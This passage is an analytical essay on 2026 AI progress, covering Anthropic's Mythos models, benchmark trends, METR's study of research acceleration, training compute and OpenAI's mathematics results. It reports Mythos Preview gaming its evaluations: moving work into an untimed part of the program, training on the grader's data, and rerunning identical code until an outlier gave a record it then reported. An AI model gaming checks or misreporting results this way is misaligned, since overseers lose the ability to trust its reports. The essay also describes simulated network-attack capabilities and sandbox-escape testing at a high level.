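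The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists the slopes behind those two ratios. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 points a year after it. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slopes are 15.7 and 67.4. The later slope more than doubles because moving the breakpoint leaves only two models on the later line, released 61 days apart.

A slope drawn through two points 61 days apart is very sensitive to small errors. The essay estimates the two scores from Anthropic's graph at about 153 and 161. Eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, three times the earlier slope. If Mythos Preview's true score were 3 points lower, the new slope would be 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, it would be 1.5 times as steep. The announcement date was partly a business decision, because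 Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24.

Anthropic admits that the test is imprecise, because few benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview. It computed the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars therefore show how much the score varies with the choice of benchmarks from Anthropic's collection, but not whether the whole collection favours the kind of work Mythos Preview does well. Anthropic also says the size of the bend varied a lot when it changed the data and method.

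It also checked whether every new model looks like a break when it arrives, by refitting the index for each past release using only the data available on that date. The ratio stayed well above 1 at every breakpoint it reported, so I would trust the direction of the change much more than its size.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an outside analysis by the technologist Ramez Naam, who used a Claude Opus model to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. The jump looked smaller after the conversion. The essay presents the analysis as unverified and notes that at least one older model's score didn't match the public figure.

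The essay also converts the jump into a time horizon. It starts from a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, assumes that the past relationship between the two measures still holds, and estimates 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's task suite couldn't confirm that estimate because its results were unreliable above 16 hours. The closest check is Anthropic's automated research tasks. Mythos Preview passed two of the three tasks whose pass mark Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of skilled human work.

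### Large gains and small ones

The table compares scores from Anthropic's card. The last column is the share of Opus 4.6's lost marks that Mythos Preview recovered.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Lost marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 (written proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 68% |
| GraphWalks (following links through very long texts) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 67% |
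| SWE-bench Pro (harder software fixes) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 67% | 83% | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 37% |
| Second long biology task | 91% | 94% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 28% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 25% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7% | 86.9% | 20% |
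| MMMLU (academic knowledge in 14 languages) | 91.1% | 92.7% | 18% |
| First long biology task | 79% | 81% | 10% |

The gains are large in mathematics, software and long documents, and small in general knowledge and biology. Opus 4.6 was already near the maximum on several of the tests with small gains, but that doesn't explain the small gain on the first biology task, where a fifth of the marks were still available. Results from trials with people were also mixed. Biologists who planned a difficult laboratory procedure with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. In another trial, expert graders found the results consistent with those of earlier models.

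None of the gains in the table is a new ability in the strict sense. Opus 4.6 scored far above zero on every test, so repeated attempts and a good checker would have closed some of the gap. The improvement is in reliability, which matters a lot to users. If the work resembled SWE-bench Verified, a programmer who had to repair one fix in five would now repair one in sixteen.

The size of the gain also depends on which company's earlier model is used for comparison. On the mathematical olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher than Anthropic's earlier model but only 2.4 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had already scored 95.2%. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was larger in software, at 20 points on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%.

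On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos Preview made only a small gain over Opus 4.6, but it used about a fifth as many tokens per task (226,000 versus 1.11 million). Its price per token was five times higher, so a customer would have paid about the same for each task.

Public test questions sometimes leak into training data, and Anthropic found signs that its models had memorised some SWE-bench solutions. It used another Claude model to flag suspicious answers and removed the flagged problems for all models. At the filter's main setting, this narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation explains little of the gain. The olympiad took place after the model's training data ended. Two of the three judges of Mythos Preview's solutions were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60.

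### Cybersecurity

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its security skills, which come closest to a new ability. Outside testers ran an early version on private "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must exploit a series of weaknesses to reach a set goal. Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that no frontier model had completed before and that would take an expert more than 10 hours.

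The strict test is whether earlier models would fail at any budget, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts or tokens those models had. The budget clearly mattered, because Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the token limit. The network was also an easy target, with no active defences and little monitoring. The same early version of Mythos Preview failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (an isolated test computer).

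The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later had access to the version that Anthropic's partners received. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that version completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. If two models were equally good, a 3 to 0 result would come up about one time in ten, but chance is a much weaker explanation when several other models all score zero.

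Mythos Preview's skill at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks is another candidate for a new ability, but the evidence is weaker because Opus 4.6 could occasionally do the same. In Anthropic's first test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better on a formal version of the test. In principle, someone with Opus 4.6 could have made up the difference by trying several hundred times, since a program can check whether an attack works. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes also came from just two flaws, although it kept its lead when Anthropic removed them.

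Epoch AI measured how far models rose above trend in security using an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models construct attacks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to testers comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks they used were also too close to saturation to show a gap between the models, but newer, harder benchmarks did show one.

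#### Finding flaws with smaller models

The case for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and spending much more on older models might also have produced a spike.

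Two cases suggest that older or smaller models could do much of this work. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

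A tool that finds flaws in code also needs to avoid flagging much harmless code, because people have to check its reports. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages, five of which contain a flaw. A small model that flags 90% of the flaws and 5% of the harmless passages produces about 500 false alarms, which would take a person 250 hours to check at half an hour each. A model that finds the same flaws but flags only 0.1% of the harmless passages produces about 10 false alarms, and a person can check all its reports in a day.

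Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Its skill at building attacks helps, since a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Even the curl maintainers, who were otherwise unimpressed, remarked on how few false alarms there were. On this view, the models differ mainly in how much human labour they require, but 250 hours may be more than a volunteer project can spare.

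### Research work and its failures

One outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depends on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. Judging by how people did on a simplified version, an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. The researchers who designed the problem called the model a significant step up in usefulness for real research.

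This is a single problem, and it was unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined, gave quick feedback and depended on little outside code. Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight partly because it ran out of time. The testers also blamed its poor judgement of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions.

Mythos Preview set new records on Anthropic's automated research tasks, with one exception. On a task where the model must make a piece of low-level code run faster, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (different software around the model). On this task, better tools improved the result more than a new model did, though nobody has reported how Mythos Preview performs with the same scaffold.

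Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen on these tasks before. In one, it moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In the other, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores.

The card includes three examples of ordinary work going wrong:

- Asked to write a technical tutorial, the model made four separate factual errors that the user had to catch, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts.
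- Asked whether a piece of code was necessary, it gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. A single test, which the user had to request, showed that both were wrong.
- Asked to make a program faster, it ran about 160 further experiments after it had finished, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result.

Anthropic says several employees had worked for months on problems like these, and it doesn't expect better prompting to solve them. These examples are more informative than another benchmark score because they show how a model can beat the human pass marks on most of the tests and still need close supervision. In every case the model failed to check, and no program was checking the work.

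Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The main weaknesses they named were managing vague tasks that last a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, and checking its own work. Anthropic suspects both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

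### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic says it takes the figure seriously, but estimates that this gain speeds up overall AI progress by less than a factor of two. It thinks doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold.

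Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold gain and what it would imply. One clear way to define the gain is as the number of times faster every employee would have to work without AI, in meetings and planning as well as coding, for Anthropic to be indifferent between that and keeping its AI. On that definition, the post gives a best guess of about 1.55 times.

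A person can honestly report a much higher number for the tasks they do now, because these include tasks that became worth doing only once AI made them quick. For example, an engineer might ask a model for ten charts that would have taken all day to make by hand. Without AI, the engineer would have made one chart or none.

The second disagreement is about how staff speed turns into progress. Research needs people and also computing power for experiments, so doubling the speed of the people alone doesn't double the output. The post assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. If staff work $s$ times faster and the compute for experiments stays the same, overall progress speeds up by

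$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,s^{a} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where $a$ is the weight of human labour in algorithmic research. The post's central guess for $a$ is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to all three.

| Weight of labour ($a$) | Progress if staff work 4 times faster | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | about 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
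| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's figure of forty requires the weight to be about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value the post considers plausible. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much experiments limit research, which Anthropic can judge better than any outsider. But Anthropic hasn't published its model, and at Redwood Research's central values a fortyfold gain would speed up progress more than fivefold. If Redwood Research is right, Anthropic is far too confident in its safety margin.

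The survey provides little support for this argument. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that it was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of 1.25 times, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic warned against treating quick reactions to such a question as reliable. In *When AI builds itself*, it also said that an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes per day almost certainly overstates the real gain.

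The better evidence for a modest effect comes from Anthropic's follow-up on specific claims. In the first weeks, some employees reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic's argument about timing is weaker. The company says that if AI helped cause the bend in its curve, the help must have come from older models, so the bend is little evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect on research. Redwood Research replies that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

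### Whether size caused the gain

Anthropic attributes the gains to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who had made their advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It hasn't published the advances because it considers them sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more detail.

Many outsiders suspected that the model was simply larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about $10^{27}$ operations (FLOP) to train it, judging by the company's total compute. A comment under Greenblatt's post *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at a similar number from the hardware. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do $4 \times 10^{20}$ low-precision operations a second. If they spend 40% of three months doing useful work, the total is

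$$4 \times 10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}$$

This calculation shows that Anthropic could probably have afforded such a run, which is a long way from showing that it made one.

Eight months later, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which made the guess look high. Kaplan wrote that many took far less, as IT之家 reports, and McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

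Neither of them has said whether Mythos Preview is one of the models below $10^{26}$. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that Anthropic's figures undermine proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, replied that the claim covers "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more.

A count of the releases supports Nesov. Anthropic's 2026 models include at least eight from the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus tiers, and four from the Mythos and Fable line, counting each Fable and its Mythos twin as one model. "Most" would be true even if all four had used far more than $10^{26}$. Anthropic also said that some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier, but it could have meant Opus 4.6 or Opus 5.5.

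Nesov uses a figure of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview and may well share its pretrained model. These operations are of higher precision than those in the 1.3 × 10²⁷ estimate, and an H100 does only about half as many of them per second. Converted to the same kind of operation, the two estimates differ by a factor of about two.

I think Mythos Preview probably took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and $10^{27}$ is a reasonable upper guess. The leaked tier and the price suggest a larger model than Opus, but no published number confirms this.

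Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, provides better evidence about the effect of size. It came out on April 16, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks, but that Anthropic conceded it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Its AECI score was almost exactly on the old trend line. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a newsletter review of the model's system card, takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its extra size.

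If the departure had come from a method that works on any model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But Opus 4.7 may have started from an older pretrained model, in which case a new pretraining method couldn't have helped it. Size and research could also both have contributed, since the unpublished advance may have made a larger model worth training.

A jump in model size alone would raise scores once, after which they would improve at the old pace. That seems to be only part of what happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted AECI scores that METR had published, leaving out the Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos fits the points quite well, but only if the slope after it is also about 1.63 times as steep as before.

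### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released the successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same parameters according to their *System Card* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It released Mythos 5, without those safeguards, only to trusted partners.

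For most people, this was the first chance to notice any gain, because Mythos Preview had few users. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Access was soon interrupted when Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 to comply with US export controls. It restored them on July 1 (Willison, 2026).

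Early users of Mythos Preview reported a difference, and some said that for the first time they could leave a model alone with a task of many hours. They were Anthropic staff and invited testers, so their enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. Customers who bought Fable 5 that summer got most of the same abilities, but by design they did not get the security skills that had made Mythos Preview famous.

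Mythos 5 improved on those skills only modestly. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks, it finished 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The 7.5-point gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 took two months. Mythos Preview scored 12.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, a model of a different tier.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's capabilities were on the expected trendline, and METR's tests were consistent with that. That trendline can't be the one from before Mythos Preview. Judging by scores read off Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above the old line, which would not have reached that level until August. Mythos 5 arrived in June and was more capable still. Progress therefore continued from the higher level, at a pace Anthropic no longer found surprising.

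## Whether progress since Mythos Preview has sped up or flattened

Mythos 5 was above the old trend line, and Anthropic judged it to be on the new one. But a single model released two months after Mythos Preview couldn't show whether the new line was steeper than the old one or only higher. By December 2026, there were eight months of later models to compare, and METR had published two relevant studies.

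### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI finds that progress on its own index sped up by 90% from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. Part of the acceleration in the index comes from how little it rose just before. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later. The best score then rose 27 points by November 2025, or about 16 points a year. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so progress between those two models may have been faster than their scores suggest.

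In April 2026, Epoch AI ran its curve-fitting test on four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fitted each of these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep as the other.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed their RL at that kind of work. If that explains the result, the acceleration is limited to the skills companies train for. Epoch AI warns that its other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores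 from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

Neither analysis can show whether progress sped up or flattened after Mythos Preview. The index table ends in December 2025, and the April report came out nine days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Time horizons on longer tasks

METR's early 2026 task suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model could do most of those 31, METR had almost nothing left to fit a curve to. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year.

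The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Getting from there to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only a rough check, but the pace is close to METR's.

It is less clear whether 3.6 months is a speed-up. Horizons doubled about every four months on the earlier version of METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the difference is about 10%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by up to nearly 10%. The horizons have therefore kept growing at roughly the same exponential rate, with no flattening and not much further acceleration.

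The horizons are much less certain than their growth. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who failed raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that defeats many people is harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that only METR has the data to test. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their fast times make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time may be shorter than estimated.

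The 50% success rate that defines a 27-hour horizon is also an average across tasks, so the model's chance on any one 27-hour job can be higher or lower. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who pays for ten attempts at a job will therefore gain less than the 50% figure suggests.

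METR's update has "getting harder to measure" in its title, and cost is part of the reason. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, or $384,000 at $120 an hour, and some of those attempts will fail. Reviewers also have to read suspicious runs by hand, because models sometimes score points without doing the task.

Long jobs with a checkable answer are rare, and may not resemble the long jobs that matter. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America. METR finds that models are improving on work that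 is hard to score, but from a much lower level.

Experiments with people have also become harder to run. METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by deciding task by task whether they may use it. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that some developers held back tasks they would hate to do without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. These are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the experiment would understate the gain.

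Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that the doubt about whether the ECI's units are equally spaced extends to every such trend, because no measure of AI has a unit that always means the same amount of improvement. The objection applies to any claim that progress is now some number of times faster, including the one METR made about Anthropic in November, but not to claims about the direction of progress.

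### METR's study of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR researchers used Anthropic's internal data to assess whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report.

The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on pretraining and RL efficiency, training compute by area, Anthropic's spending on AI agents, and its records of what each staff member had contributed. They also interviewed about 15 key people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

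METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also reports no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

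METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

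The scores Kaplan published in December suggest that even the public models have been improving faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September. That is a rise of 24 to 33 points a year, depending on the exact date in September, compared with about 15.5 before late 2025. Two scores with wide error bars prove little alone, but they are consistent with METR's trend, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year.

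That pace is also almost exactly the 28.8 points a year at the low end of Anthropic's slope-ratio test in April, and the estimate has stayed there with seven more months of models included. The faster pace seems to have begun before Mythos Preview and continued after it. However, *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that METR saw confidential evidence that the acceleration may itself be increasing.

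Outsiders cannot check that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. METR could only disclose that this had happened and which findings depended on the removed material. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a real reason, but it was also convenient for the company, which was two weeks away from selling shares.

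Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a further worry, that METR is a weak check on Anthropic because it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that it found what it was looking for.

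METR gives reasons to doubt the speedup. The AECI consists of checkable tasks, so it may overstate the gain in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. But METR also says that benchmark gains have sometimes understated gains in real use, and that further automation of research could speed up progress more.

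### How much of the speed-up comes from scale

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, though, and contributed to progress then, as it presumably still does. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic late.

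We can roughly divide the current pace by source if we also assume, as Redwood Research did for its own estimates, that a third of progress used to come from larger training runs. We also suppose that this third has continued unchanged and that AI's help accounts for 80% of METR's acceleration, however large that turns out to be.

| Pace relative to before October 2025 | Larger training runs | AI's help with research | Everything else |
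|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 26% | 18% | 56% |
| 2 times | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| 3 times | 11% | 53% | 36% |

METR's central estimate is that larger training runs account for about a sixth of Anthropic's current progress. The estimate depends on two assumptions that nobody outside Anthropic can test, but it is consistent with what Anthropic has said about the modest size of most of its 2026 training runs.

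Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR could still be right, because training compute is only one input. Anthropic also pays for staff, data and the computing power for experiments, and AI agents use inference compute whenever they write code or run experiments. If scaling includes all of these, its share is well above a sixth.

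Anthropic's staff give the largest estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this is double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. By Redwood Research's formula, a true twelvefold gain in productivity would nearly triple the pace of progress, and a gain of about fivefold would double it. METR thinks AI caused only part of the doubling in pace, so staff probably overestimate their productivity gain by a factor of more than two.

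Basu reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led fewer than 1% of the company's research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with people still supervising. This measures use, which could rise because managers trust the model more or because they are in a hurry. People told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

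METR's study covers only Anthropic, and scale may have mattered more at OpenAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier model in the series had used more than the one before. One reason was a shortage of chips. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, which OpenAI needed to serve users and run experiments. If the company resumed larger runs in 2026, as Epoch AI's researchers expected, some of its gains that year came from scaling it had put off.

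### The mathematics results of October 2026

Benchmarks can't show whether a model does something no one has done before, because their answers must already be known. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI began testing its models on open problems after they saturated its mathematics benchmarks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. These solve or make significant progress on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

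The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, it made progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. The Xena Project, which promotes proofs that a computer can check, counted such proofs in about 45% of the papers.

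International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another resolves the free group factor problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebras open since the 1940s.

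This is the closest thing in 2026 to a qualitative gain in the strict sense. OpenAI had already tried older models on open problems, where a proof checker can identify even a rare success, but earlier AI results in mathematics were mostly isolated. The case is strong but incomplete, because nobody has reported running an older model thousands of times on these particular problems.

The results also didn't require enormous inference budgets. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took compute equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks earlier, which took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. Including failures, each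 group of results took about 32 hours if the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems. That is still little compute for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that models now improve only by using more compute on each answer.

However, mathematics is the extreme case of a field where a machine can check the work, so the results are excellent evidence of mathematical ability but of limited use for judging performance in a job with no proof checker.

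### Reliability and use

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of scaling, told Time's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* in November 2024 that companies had based predictions on what they thought were mathematical laws, and that the systems weren't meeting those predictions. He thought the field had finally "hit a wall". His claim about ability has held up poorly. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. In late 2026, the better evidence that gains are marginal is in how reliable models are and how much companies benefit from them.

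Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%.

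Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the rest and gets about 24 wrong, so 71% of its answers are right. The other guesses on 4% and gets about two wrong, so 97% of its answers are right. Since both know the same amount, the guessing rate measures reliability, not ability. A high rate is a serious fault in a leading model because users often can't tell a guess from knowledge. But the rate ranges from 4% to 59% among models from the same season, so it seems to depend more on how each company trains its models than on a limit on what scaling can do.

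OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on real research tasks of different lengths inside the companies. Naam calculates from this data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a correction in the agents' favour for vague or impossible requests. Forecasts based on benchmark scores give task lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

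Some of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time skilled people new to the project would take, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a large gap of three to four times. Agents do better when judged at a lower success rate. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent that completes nearly half of three-hour tasks but less than 80% of half-hour ones is often failing for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context or a broken tool. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's numbers measure reliability on messy work, so they are good evidence that a 27-hour horizon does not mean 27 hours of delegated work, but weaker evidence that ability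 has stopped growing.

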